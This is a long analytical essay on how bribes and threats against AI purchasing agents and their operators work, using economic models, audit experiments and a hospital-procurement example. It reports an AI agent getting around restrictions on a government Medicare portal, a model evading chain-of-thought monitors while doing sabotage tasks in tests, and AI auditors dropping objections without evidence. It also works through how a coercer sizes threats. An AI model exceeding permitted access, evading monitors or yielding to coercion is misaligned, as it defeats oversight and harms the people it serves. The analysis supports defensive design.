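Sometimes a person making a threat is only telling the other side what they would do anyway, such as match a competitor's price cut. Schelling's essay on bargaining focuses more on threats to do something the threatener would rather not do. The threat to publish the files is of this kind, because once the order has gone to a rival, publishing won't bring it back and may lead the police to the supplier. The supplier therefore has to convince the contractor that it would publish anyway. Schelling suggests several ways to do this, including staking one's reputation on the threat, or handing the decision to someone whose pay depends on carrying it out and who bears none of the consequences.

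A threat that depends on conduct has to be tied to something the threatener can see. If the conduct is hidden, the threatener may have to punish something closely related to it, as when a government penalises people for carrying weapons because it can't observe every use of them. The terms should also leave little room for judgement, because after a refusal neither side wants the punishment to happen, and both will look for a reason to say the terms don't apply.

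The victim must also be able to see the punishment. In Schelling's example, the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. This lacked plausibility because the agency had not yet set the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything.

A transferable proof of what the agent did would let the supplier see the act and tie a threat to it precisely. Withholding that proof protects the contractor in roughly the way a secret ballot protects a voter.

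Schelling also remarks that rotating watchmen and police officers, or assigning them in random pairs, protects them from threats as well as limiting bribes. A threat can't work if it doesn't reach its target in time, so the hospital group could wait until just before each large order and then draw one of five contractors at random to run it. A supplier with files stolen from one contractor could then use them as a threat on only about one order in five. Rotating copies of the same model would help much less, because whichever copy runs will read the same message from the supplier.

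### How much harm is enough

The model of bribery extends to threats. Suppose the supplier threatens a harm *H* and carries it out with probability *k* if the agreed evidence of the favour doesn't appear. As before, the evidence appears with probability *h* if the contractor steers the agent and *f* if the contractor doesn't, and steering costs the contractor *c*.

A contractor who steers can expect to lose *c* + (1 − *h*)*kH*. One who refuses, or only pretends to steer, can expect to lose (1 − *f*)*kH*. The threat therefore works when

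*kH*(*h* − *f*) ≥ *c*.

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and *c*, the expected punishment when ordinary detection catches 60% of deviations, is 60. If *h* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.6, the supplier has to threaten a harm of at least 400. With perfect proof, threatening a harm of 120 is enough.

The second figure applies to an act the proof doesn't cover. If the proof covers the act, the contractor incurs the full penalty of 100 for deviating, and the harm has to be at least 200.

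| Chance of ordinary detection | Harm needed without proof | Harm needed with proof, act covered | Harm needed with proof, act not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 167 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 200 | 120 |

Proof affects threats in a similar way to bribes. For covered acts, it makes threats harder when the detection chance is below *h* − *f*, which is 0.3 here. The threshold for bribes is one third. For uncovered acts, proof always makes threats easier.

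The supplier can't always make up for a lack of proof by threatening something worse. Schelling notes that a threat big enough to succeed isn't carried out, so its size matters only if it makes the threat hard to believe. Suppose the contractor's belief in the threat falls linearly from certainty for a trivial harm to zero for a harm of 500. The product *kH* then never exceeds 125. Without proof, the supplier needs it to be 200, so no threat works. With proof, a product of only 60 is enough for an uncovered act, and the supplier can reach that by threatening a harm of 70.

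### Punishing only those who refuse

The lecture notes *credible commitments* point out that promises burden their maker when they succeed, while threats do when they fail. A supplier who offers bribes has to pay every contractor who delivers, while one who makes threats has the burden of punishing those who don't.

Without proof, the supplier also punishes some contractors who obey. In the example, a contractor who steers the agent still fails to get the supplier the order 10% of the time, and the supplier then carries out the threat half the time, so one obedient contractor in twenty is punished. This wastes the supplier's effort and weakens the reason to obey. Of the contractors who refuse, 60% escape punishment because the supplier's pumps win on their merits. Perfect proof prevents both errors by showing the supplier who obeyed.

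Suppose that punishing a contractor costs the supplier 100, and that it threatens ten contractors over an uncovered act. With proof, six give in and four refuse. The supplier punishes two of the four on average, which costs 200 in total, or about 33 for each favour. Bribes would cost 60 each. Threats are cheaper as long as at least 46% of the contractors give in.

According to the notes, a threat also usually works better for stopping someone from doing something, and a promise for getting something done, because of differences in timing, initiative and monitoring. Proof would make monitoring easier, so it may make threats more useful for demanding a positive act such as an order.

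For a threat to work, the contractor also has to believe that the supplier will leave it alone if it obeys, but a supplier with a copy of the files can always use them later. If the contractor thinks there is a 20% chance that the supplier will publish even after seeing the proof, obeying lowers the risk only from 50% to 20%. The threatened harm needed to force an uncovered act then rises from 120 to 200.

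But the proof can make the next threat easier. If it shows that the agent ran on secretly altered instructions, the supplier could threaten to send it to the hospital group unless the contractor does another favour. Another favour carries a 60% chance of losing 100, so the contractor will give in if it thinks the supplier is at least 60% likely to expose the first favour. The supplier would lose very little by sending the proof anonymously.

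### What makes a threat believable

Ellsberg likewise argues in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) that the basic difficulty with a threat is that carrying it out would be irrational or leave the threatener worse off. He lists four ways around this: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear irrational. A supplier with a valuable brand would struggle to appear irrational, but an anonymous criminal group might not.

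Reputation can also make *k* high. A group that threatens many contractors has a reason to punish the first one that refuses, because the others may hear about it. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when extortion pays, notes that effects on others can matter beyond a single encounter. Reputation works less well for an ordinary supplier that must keep its involvement secret.

Schelling also suggests dividing a large threat into small ones. A supplier with 40 stolen files could publish one each time an order arrives without proof. Each publication would do the supplier little harm, and the first few would show the contractor what to expect. This works best when proof is given separately for each order, since the supplier can then match each punishment to a refusal.

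Software could make the commitment automatic. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, which examines how advanced AI systems might make credible commitments to one another, suggests that simple mechanisms suit destructive threats even if they can't represent complex trade agreements. A program could hold the contractor's files and publish them at a deadline unless it receives a valid proof, even if publishing them would hurt the supplier. If *k* rises to 1, the harm needed for an uncovered act falls to 60, from 400 when the supplier had neither the proof nor the program.

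The program needs the proof because software can check a signature but can't easily determine whether the contractor made an honest effort. Proof may therefore increase *k* as well as the difference between *h* and *f*. This is an inference from how such programs work, and no source here describes anyone using one against an AI agent's operator.

Leskelä also gives reasons for doubt. An automatic mechanism can't adapt to unforeseen events, as false alarms in nuclear warning systems have shown, and its builder may have included a way around it. The contractor can't tell whether the supplier has kept another copy of the files, so it may doubt that obeying will end the matter even if the program is perfectly reliable. If checking that the threat is genuine would take effort, the contractor may do better not to check, whereas partners in a lawful trade both want to verify their agreement. But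 ignoring the message helps only if the supplier expects it beforehand, because once the program is running, it will release the files even if the contractor hasn't read the threat.

### What a coercer can threaten

An outsider might harm the contractor's files, servers, staff or other customers. A large supplier may also have lawful business with the contractor that it can threaten to withdraw. That threat can be quite believable, because ending a contract is legal and may cost the supplier little.

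Bribes and threats often come from the same people. A contractor can turn down a bribe and be no worse off, but it may be seriously harmed if it defies a threat. In *Plata o Plomo?*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) model groups that influence officials with both money and punishment. Punishment makes public office less rewarding, so able people have less reason to seek it. If proof of compliance exposed operators to frequent threats, the more capable ones might also choose to work elsewhere.

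Raising a contractor's pay doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Plata y Plomo*, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) find that better-paid politicians are more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement but also face more criminal violence, which they attribute to these politicians being less willing to serve criminal interests. In the simple model, a wage premium makes the contractor harder to bribe or threaten, since the contractor has more to lose by deviating. But a supplier that can no longer afford the bribe may turn to threats if it can punish the contractor at little expense.

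The supplier could instead threaten the hospital group, for instance by saying it will disable the group's appointment system unless the agent places the order. An agent loyal to the group might then comply to protect it. If steering the order costs the group 19,000 euros, and the agent compares only expected losses to the group, *c* is 19,000. With *k* at 0.5, the supplier has to threaten about 127,000 euros of damage without proof of compliance but only 38,000 with it. Giving in might save the group money that time but invite more threats. The group could reduce this risk by telling the agent to pass every threat to a person and continue with the order on its merits. The supplier could still threaten the group's managers, but they can call the police.

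A threat could also target something the model protects because of its training, such as patients' safety. Evidence on how models respond is limited. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) includes tests in which one AI agent coerced another. Models that rejected a request under threat named the coercion in 80% of cases and called it irrelevant in 77%, but these figures exclude cases in which they approved the request. As with bribes, a coercer who deals only with the model also needs the model to be able to send out a proof.

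### Extortion by the person who checks

The hospital group's own auditor could also become a coercer. If a missing proof counts as a breach, an auditor who receives the proofs can demand money from an honest contractor by threatening to claim that a proof never arrived.

*Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) analyses this kind of inside threat. An employer wants a worker to make an effort. Effort produces high output with probability *π*, while shirking always produces low output. When output is low, the employer sends a supervisor, who discovers the truth with probability *p* and otherwise finds nothing. The supervisor can hide evidence alone but needs the worker's cooperation to forge it. In the paper, bribery means paying for a false report that helps the worker, and extortion means demanding payment by threatening a false report that hurts the worker.

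Rewarding the supervisor for reporting no evidence of effort would discourage them from selling the worker a good report, but it would also tempt them to hide evidence of real effort. The employer can remove both temptations by paying the worker the same whether the supervisor reports effort or reports finding nothing. However, this wastes some of what the supervisor learns and makes shirking more attractive.

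Khalil and colleagues show that the employer does better by preventing extortion and allowing some bribery. Suppose the employer pays 100 for a report of effort. When the supervisor finds nothing, the supervisor and worker forge such a report and split the money, leaving the worker with 50 instead of 100. If *π* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.8, this happens to a shirker 20% of the time and to a hard worker only 10%. Shirkers lose money to bribes more often, so bribery acts as a crude penalty for shirking. Extortion takes money from workers who have made the effort, which weakens their incentive to work hard.

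The result assumes that the worker is risk-averse, that neither the worker nor the supervisor can have negative pay, that no honest outsider can hear appeals, and that the two can enforce their secret agreements. The supervisor must also be accurate enough to be worth using. A *p* greater than *π* is sufficient, but a lower *p* can sometimes be enough because allowing bribery makes the supervisor more useful. If the worker has all the bargaining power, the bribe is close to zero and allowing it achieves nothing. If the worker has good enough opportunities elsewhere, the employer has to offer steadier pay and extortion stops being a problem. Extortion also stops being a problem if information is hard for everyone, meaning that even the worker and supervisor together can hide it but not invent it.

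Khalil and colleagues acknowledge that Polinsky and Shavell reached a different result in 2001. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, incorruptible outsiders detect corruption, and the best policy can be to deter bribery but allow extortion, for example when an innocent person is very rarely in a position to be framed.

The model doesn't justify a hospital group tolerating bribes from suppliers. Its bribe passes between a worker and a supervisor and happens to penalise shirking, whereas a supplier's bribe rewards the contractor for deviating. The model is more useful for showing that an honest contractor needs a way to prove it complied, even if the auditor denies receiving the evidence. Khalil and colleagues note that an effective appeals process would let the employer deter both bribery and extortion, though complaints don't always get a fair hearing. They cite an account of Burma in which officials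 suspected that victims who complained were acting from malice. A proof that convinces an independent arbitrator would help, so making proofs readable only by the auditor could expose the contractor to extortion.

### Redirecting a threat

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to make threats less harmful that leaves open whether to resist them. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that outsiders can threaten something the principal doesn't care about. For example, an outsider might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business. The owner's agent could care just as much about preventing the outsider from burning $100 of the outsider's own money. The outsider can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way, but if the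 agent refuses, the business isn't harmed.

For this to work, the agent has to respond to both threats in the same way, and the outsider has to believe that it will. Oesterheld and colleagues tried four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, a form of further training, taught the model to answer threats to burn money as it would answer ordinary threats.
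- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the final answer couldn't be influenced by the original wording.
- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

They tested the methods on 101 scenarios, usually asking each model 20 times whether to give in. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or face damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

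Fine-tuning matched the responses to ordinary threats most closely. The three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The tests measured the average squared difference from the chance of giving in to an ordinary threat, so there is no single success rate. The fine-tuning tests used only GPT-3.5. That model also refused so many translations that the three-step procedure produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The procedure worked better on the other models.

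The three-step procedure had the smallest side effects overall. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1% to 5%. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10% when they didn't, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on those tests.

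These experiments don't measure how easily a deployed agent gives in. Some models initially never gave in, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. The models are also old by current standards, and they could only give in or refuse. A real contractor could call the police, but there may be no obvious equivalent when someone threatens to burn their own money.

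For the hospital group, a surrogate goal would limit the damage from a threat that fails, but it wouldn't stop the agent from placing the supplier's order. It also wouldn't help a contractor whose stolen files are the target, unless the contractor responded to threats the same way. However, an attestation could help persuade outsiders that the agent runs the three-step procedure. In that case, the hospital group would want to share proof of the agent's program with potential coercers but withhold proof of the agent's individual decisions.

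### When threats should decide the matter

Proof changes whether a threat works only if the harm the coercer can inflict lies between the amounts needed with and without proof. At a detection chance of 0.6, that range is 120 to 400 for an uncovered act. A supplier that can inflict only 80 isn't dangerous even with proof. If it can inflict 500, it is dangerous without proof too, and the hospital group should deal with the source of the supplier's power, for example by having the contractor secure its files.

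The hospital group can also largely ignore threats when outsiders already see the favour clearly. If the supplier's pumps are so poor that they would win only 10% of the time without help, *f* is 0.1 and the harm needed without proof is 150, not much more than the 120 needed with it. Threats also matter little if outsiders can't find out who runs the agent, or if they have no believable way to hurt the operator or the hospital group.

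Threats that depend on seeing compliance should weigh most heavily when an outsider can do harm easily and repeatedly, and wants small favours that only a proof would reveal. The number of potential bribers and the size of their budgets are then poor measures of the danger, because one coercer with stolen files may be enough. In the earlier example, proof prevented unbribed deviations in 13 of every 100 orders. If each coerced deviation does as much harm as an unbribed one, proof stops being worthwhile once more than 13 orders in 100 come under a threat that works only because the coercer can see the proof. That rate would be extraordinary for orders of gloves and sutures, but perhaps not for an agent whose operator has already had its files stolen by a criminal group.

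## Whether ordinary detection is enough

The price of a bribe and the harm needed for a threat to work both depend on *d*, the chance that the hospital group catches a deviation by ordinary detection. The examples so far use assumed values, such as 0.25 and 0.6, with no account of what determines them. If audits, logs and complaints already make *d* high, proof adds little to the group's oversight, but a supplier who wants to check whether a bribe worked may still gain a lot from that proof.

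### Penalties, random audits and repeated orders

In the simple model, the contractor weighs only the expected penalty *dF*, so the hospital group can make up for weak evidence about any single order with a larger penalty, up to what the contractor can pay.

The group doesn't have to check every order either. Suppose a thorough audit finds 90% of deviations. With *F* at 100, auditing every order gives an expected penalty of 90, auditing two in three gives 60, and auditing one in five gives 18. This works only if the contractor can't predict which orders the group will audit, so the group should pick them at random after the contractor has placed them.

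Several weak pieces of evidence can also add up to a strong one. In the pump example, the bribing supplier would win 60% of the time on merit and 90% of the time with the contractor's help, so a single win is weak evidence of bribery. Suppose each of the group's twenty hospitals places a similar order, and the group investigates if this supplier wins 17 or more. If the orders are independent, an honest contractor has a 1.6% chance of triggering an investigation, while a contractor who helps the supplier on every order has an 87% chance. The group needs a reasonable estimate of how often the supplier would win honestly, perhaps from its records under an earlier contractor.

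A supplier that bribes the contractor once sees only one result and can't send an auditor to inspect the contractor's logs, so it would learn much more from proof than the group would. The difference is smaller for a supplier that bribes the contractor on all twenty orders, because it can count its wins as easily as the group can.

Ordinary detection also reduces how much money proof can save. In the earlier example with 20 unbribed violations a year, proof saved enough to cover the cost of two extra bribed pump orders. If random audits and complaints had already cut the violations to eight a year, proof would save only 16,000 euros, less than the 19,000 euros one bribed order costs.

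### Where imperfect evidence fails

Expected penalties work badly against rare, irreversible harm. Suppose the agent buys a contaminated blood thinner that injures patients and causes 50 million euros in damage. A contractor that has 2 million euros in assets can't lose more than that, even if detection is certain. The group also can't wait for a pattern to emerge over twenty orders. Proof that arrives after the order wouldn't prevent the harm either. The ordering system would have to check the proof before releasing the order, or a pharmacist would have to approve the purchase.

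Some deviations leave almost no trace. An agent that scores a rival's pump slightly low for quality looks much like an agent making an honest judgement. Suppose *d* is only 0.02 for this favour. The supplier can hardly see the favour either, so let *h* stay at 0.9 and *f* be 0.85. The price of the favour is 36 without proof and 100 with proof that covers it, so proof helps. But if auditors can raise *d* to just 0.1, the price without proof is 180, and proof makes the favour cheaper. A little detection has a large effect because the supplier's own uncertainty adds so much to the price it has to pay.

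A penalty also fails to deter those with little to lose, like the departing engineer or the model that owns nothing, even if detection is certain. The group then has to discover the deviation in time to cancel the order or replace the model, so fast detection helps it more than a severe penalty.

### When the auditor can take bribes too

All of this assumes that the hospital group's auditors are honest. Olken (2007) points out in *Monitoring Corruption* that the people who monitor and punish officials may be corruptible themselves. More monitoring might then move money from one official to another without reducing corruption.

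Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) set out the model that economists generally use for this problem. A principal employs an agent to do some work and a supervisor to learn something about it that the agent would rather hide. The supervisor and the agent can agree on a lie and share the proceeds. Tirole assumes that the supervisor has *hard information*, which people can hide but not invent. An attestation is hard information because a contractor can withhold it but can't fake it. A log file that the contractor can edit is *soft information*, which people can invent.

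In the 1986 model, the supervisor and the agent both dislike risk, there is no limit to what they can lose, and side payments between them cost nothing to make. *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (Baliga 1999) uses Tirole's simpler 1992 version, in which both parties care only about their expected income, neither can have negative pay, and part of a side payment may be lost in transfer.

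When the 1992 version is applied to the hospital group, the contractor is Tirole's agent and an outside auditor is the supervisor. Running the purchasing service costs the contractor either 100 or 60, with equal probability, and the group doesn't know which. The service is worth more than 140 to the group, so it would rather pay 100 every time than offer 60 and go without the service half the time. When the cost is 60, the auditor has an 80% chance of discovering this. Otherwise the auditor finds nothing.

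The group pays the contractor 100 without an auditor, but only 60 when an auditor shows that the cost is low. The contractor would therefore pay up to 40 to keep that finding hidden. If 30% of any bribe is lost, for example to middlemen's fees, at most 28 reaches the auditor. The group must then pay the auditor 28 for each finding of low cost to make honesty worthwhile. This reduces the group's expected cost from 100 to 95.2, compared with 84 if the auditor couldn't take bribes.

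In general, the auditor saves the group

*qa*(1 − *k*)Δ,

where *q* is the chance that the cost is low, *a* is the chance that the auditor then discovers it, *k* is the share of a side payment that arrives, and Δ is the difference between the two costs. If the whole payment arrives, *k* is 1 and the auditor saves nothing.

This contract fails if the information is soft, because an auditor who has found nothing can claim to have found a low cost and collect the 28. In the example, the auditor could profit from this 10% of the time, when the cost is low but the audit has missed it. (If the cost is really 100, the contractor won't work for 60, and the auditor gets nothing.) Baliga's solution is to have the contractor, who knows what the auditor found, report at the same time as the auditor. If the contractor then provides the service, the group pays as follows.

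| Reports | Contractor gets | Auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both report a low cost | 60 | 28 |
| Both report that the auditor found nothing | 100 | 0 |
| The reports differ | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who lies alone now gets nothing, and the auditor and contractor can't profit from lying together either. If the auditor has found a low cost and both report that it found nothing, the contractor gains 40. But the auditor wants at least 28 for giving up the reward, and getting 28 to the auditor costs the contractor the whole 40. The group's expected cost is 95.2, the same as with hard information. The group might be tempted to bribe one of them to send a report that doesn't match the other's, since it would then pay neither. Baliga therefore has the group forfeit a large sum whenever the reports differ.

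This result implies that the hospital group may gain nothing from making evidence unforgeable if two parties know the same fact and the group can compare their reports. An unforgeable record would replace the contractor's word, but the payments already give the contractor a reason to tell the truth.

The saving still depends on *k* being less than 1. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) drops that assumption. In its model, side payments lose no value, but the supervisor doesn't know the agent's exact cost, so must propose a joint lie without knowing how much the agent would gain. Some lies that would benefit both therefore don't happen, which makes the supervisor worth employing. If the supervisor knows the cost exactly, the two can act as a single party and supervision is useless. The most useful auditor therefore knows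 something about the contractor's costs but not everything.

All these models assume that colluders can rely on each other's promises, which is what a transferable proof might provide. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues describe full enforcement as a simplification that shows the most collusion could achieve, and note that earlier work attributed enforcement to trust, reciprocity or repeated dealing. A principal whose auditor and contractor distrust each other should therefore do better than the models predict, but could lose that advantage if the two could use such a proof. Proof might also raise *k* by making expensive middlemen unnecessary. If *k* rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the auditor would save the group 1.6 instead of 4.8. These effects of proof are inferences, since neither paper considers proof of a side deal.

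Baliga's cross-check can also fail if an outsider pays for a lie. Suppose the auditor has discovered a steered order instead of a low cost. In the example, the contractor and the auditor only break even on a joint lie, so a small payment from the supplier would make lying profitable. The group would have to raise the auditor's reward to match that payment.

The payments also leave room for extortion. An auditor who has found nothing gets nothing whether or not the reports match, so it loses nothing by threatening to report a low cost. A contractor whose cost actually is low would lose a profit of 40 and might pay to avoid that. Baliga's definition of collusion covers only deals that make both parties better off, so it doesn't address this threat. Hard information would remove the threat, which is a reason to want proof even if the group already catches enough deviations.

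### Audits of village roads

Olken's experiment tested whether audits reduce corruption. It covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with money from a national programme. A typical village received about $8,800. Normally, the government's audit agency checked about 4% of these projects. After receiving their funding but before starting construction, officials in 283 of the villages learned that the agency would certainly audit them.

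To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The missing money was the difference between the village's reported spending and this independent estimate. Olken also built test roads to find out how much material builders normally lose, so that ordinary waste wouldn't count as theft.

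Missing spending on roads averaged 27.7% in the villages without a guaranteed audit and 19.2% in those with one. The difference was marginally significant (*p* = 0.058), but a broader measure that included smaller related projects gave a similar result with stronger support (*p* = 0.034). Auditing some villages during construction as well as afterwards made no significant difference, which suggests that the threat of an audit, rather than corrections by the auditors, reduced the theft. Olken concludes that the audits were worth their cost.

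Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were breaches of procedure. In 38% of villages, officials hadn't followed the tendering rules, and in 17%, they lacked enough receipts. Such findings are suspicious but rarely prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The threat of an audit seemed to matter most to village heads who faced re-election within two years. In their villages, the estimates imply that audits cut missing spending to about 6%. Raising *d* therefore requires both frequent audits and evidence good enough to act on.

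Better records might have turned some of those suspicions into cases. For instance, an unforgeable record of deliveries could have shown whether a village received the gravel it paid for, which is an argument for proof of specific events. But what the auditors checked would still have mattered. They examined accounts and construction but not whether workers were related to officials, and officials in audited villages gave more jobs to family members. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that officials replaced one form of corruption with another, though they may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

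Audits may also discourage other people from keeping watch. Olken separately sent out hundreds of invitations to village meetings where officials had to account for the money, and in some villages included anonymous comment forms. This raised attendance by about 40% but had little effect on missing spending on average. *Monitoring Corruption* (2020), a working paper that builds on the same experiment, finds a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, who wrote it, argue that people monitor less when a credible authority is already doing it. If a hospital's nurses think cryptography guarantees an honest purchase, they might likewise stop reporting pumps that seem a poor choice, and the group would lose a way to notice deviations the proof doesn't cover.

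### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed auditors' incentives rather than the number of audits. Industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year, and the plants in the experiment chose and paid their own auditors. Under the rules, an auditor who cheated could lose its certificate, and a plant could be closed. But almost nobody checked the auditors' readings. Some auditors charged less than the measurements would have cost them.

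Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement in 473 plants over two years. For a random half of the plants, they

- assigned the auditor at random,
- paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund,
- had an independent agency repeat 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, and
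- in the second year, linked the auditor's pay to accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported that a pollutant was within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollutant was within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from choosing more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

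The hospital group could copy most of this arrangement by choosing the auditor itself, paying a fixed fee, and having someone else repeat one audit in five. A favourable report means little if the contractor chooses and pays the auditor who certifies its agent. The Gujarat scheme didn't need measurements that nobody could forge. It also had an advantage over transferable proof, because the repeat readings went to the people running the scheme, not to someone who might have paid for a false report.

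### Detecting misconduct by AI agents in late 2026

AI agents can leave much more detailed records than a village road crew, but a record helps only when someone looks at it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* describes how, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and accessed non-public files. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, when an incident elsewhere led it to review earlier activity, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post summarising OpenAI's account. The company notified the government on 10 September by writing to a public inbox.

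Detection therefore took about eight weeks, and the government didn't hear about the breach until 84 days after it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had missed it. OpenAI said that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

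This is only one case, and nobody is known to have paid for the breach, but it shows how long a deviation can stay hidden even from a company that has the records. A purchasing agent that places ten orders a week would place 120 in 84 days. By then, a supplier could have delivered the pumps and a bribed engineer could have left. The hospital group would also depend on its contractor to disclose what the contractor found, and a bribed contractor has reason to hide it. The group should therefore keep its own copy of the agent's orders and messages and examine a sample every week. If the copy is sent as events happen, the contractor can't rewrite it later, but it isn't proof because the contractor can still send false entries.

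Proof might not have revealed the Medicare breach sooner. If the agent's approved program allowed it to reach the portal, an attestation that the agent ran on that program would have been valid throughout. A gateway that recorded every outside connection could have helped, but only if a person or an automated check recognised the connection to the portal as improper.

Companies also monitor models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. This can reveal a motive that the action doesn't show, for example that an agent chose a supplier because it was offered a bribe. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this model is harder to monitor this way than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to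 avoid the monitors, it could sometimes do so while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how often it would do so in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra respects security restrictions better than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If those flags relied partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop might have occurred because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

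Models' reasoning may keep getting harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

When a model's reasoning becomes less readable, monitors lose evidence of why it gave an answer. A proof of computation wouldn't replace that evidence, because it establishes only which model produced the answer. The hospital group would still have to judge the agent by its actions and their results. Less readable reasoning mainly weakens detection when the supplier bribes the model. If the supplier bribes the contractor, the contractor could edit the reasoning, so the group shouldn't rely on it, however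 readable it is, unless it comes directly from the model's provider.

Measured detection rates depend heavily on the task. In the insurance tests by Hua and colleagues, the lower rate was 64%. If ordinary detection in purchasing matched that rate, and the supplier could see the favour as well as before, a bribe would cost 192 without proof and 100 with proof that covers the act. But the detection rate could be far lower for violations that a bribed contractor chooses because they are hard to detect.

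### AI systems as auditors

A hospital group can't afford to have people read every message its agent sends, so it may want another AI system to do some of the auditing. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports a test of this in 150 cases involving procurement, exceptions to access rules, and disclosures about AI models. In each case, one AI system defended a decision that the evidence didn't quite support. An AI auditor gave a private verdict, usually read a reply from the first system, and then gave a final verdict.

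In 12% of cases, the auditor objected at first, then changed its verdict to compliant without receiving new evidence, sometimes with caveats. A reminder to stay independent and not to accept a polished explanation in place of evidence cut this to 4%. When the first system couldn't reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. This sample is too small to show that banning replies works better than the reminder, because an auditor with a true error rate of 4% would make no errors in 25 cases about a third of the time. All the cases were designed to be borderline, so the rates don't apply to ordinary audits.

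The test didn't involve bribes, but it suggests how a bribed contractor might defend a steered order without forging anything. The contractor could concede that the pumps were expensive, say that faster delivery justified the price, and promise to review the decision later. The blog post suggests that an auditor who has objected to a missing fact should approve the decision only after receiving evidence of that fact or explaining why it no longer matters. The post acknowledges that this rule is strict, since a new argument about old evidence can be good. The group could let the contractor submit new documents to the AI auditor but send its arguments to a person.

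The group can also measure how well its auditing works. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which a principal secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. The hospital group could plant 50 deviations in test orders without telling the auditor which orders are real. If the auditor finds 30 of them, the best estimate of *d* is 0.6, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. But the group can plant only deviations it has thought of, and a bribed contractor will look for others, so *d* is probably lower for bribed deviations.

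## What happened when votes could or could not be proved

Elections provide some evidence of how bribes and threats change when people can no longer prove what they did. In many countries, outsiders could see how people voted until the country switched to secret ballots, so researchers can compare what vote buyers and coercers did before and after the switch.

### Landlords and their workers in Chile

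Until 1958, each Chilean party issued its own ballot papers. To vote for the Socialists, a voter had to ask for the Socialist ballot, so it was fairly easy to tell how people voted. Baland and Robinson (2006), in *Land and Power*, study how this affected *inquilinos*, permanent farm workers who lived on their employers' estates. These workers often got the ballots they were to cast from their landlords, who also took them to the polling place. In May 1958, a new law replaced the party ballots with a single official one that listed every party.

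Like a hospital group that pays its contractor extra to stay honest, a landlord who can't observe how hard his workers try pays them a premium over what they could earn elsewhere. But if the landlord can see how his workers vote, he can also threaten to withdraw the premium from anyone who votes the wrong way. In the simplified model in Baland and Robinson (2011), *The Political Value of Land*, he controls a worker's vote when

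*R* ≥ *p* + *σ*,

where *R* is the premium, *p* is what a party pays for a vote, and *σ* is what voting freely is worth to the worker. Suppose these are 30, 10 and 5. A worker who left the estate could sell the vote to a party he liked and be 15 better off, but he would lose 30. He therefore stays and votes as the landlord wishes. The landlord collects 10 from the party and pays the worker nothing extra. A pump supplier that already gives the contractor profitable lawful work could have the same kind of power, provided it could see what the purchasing agent did.

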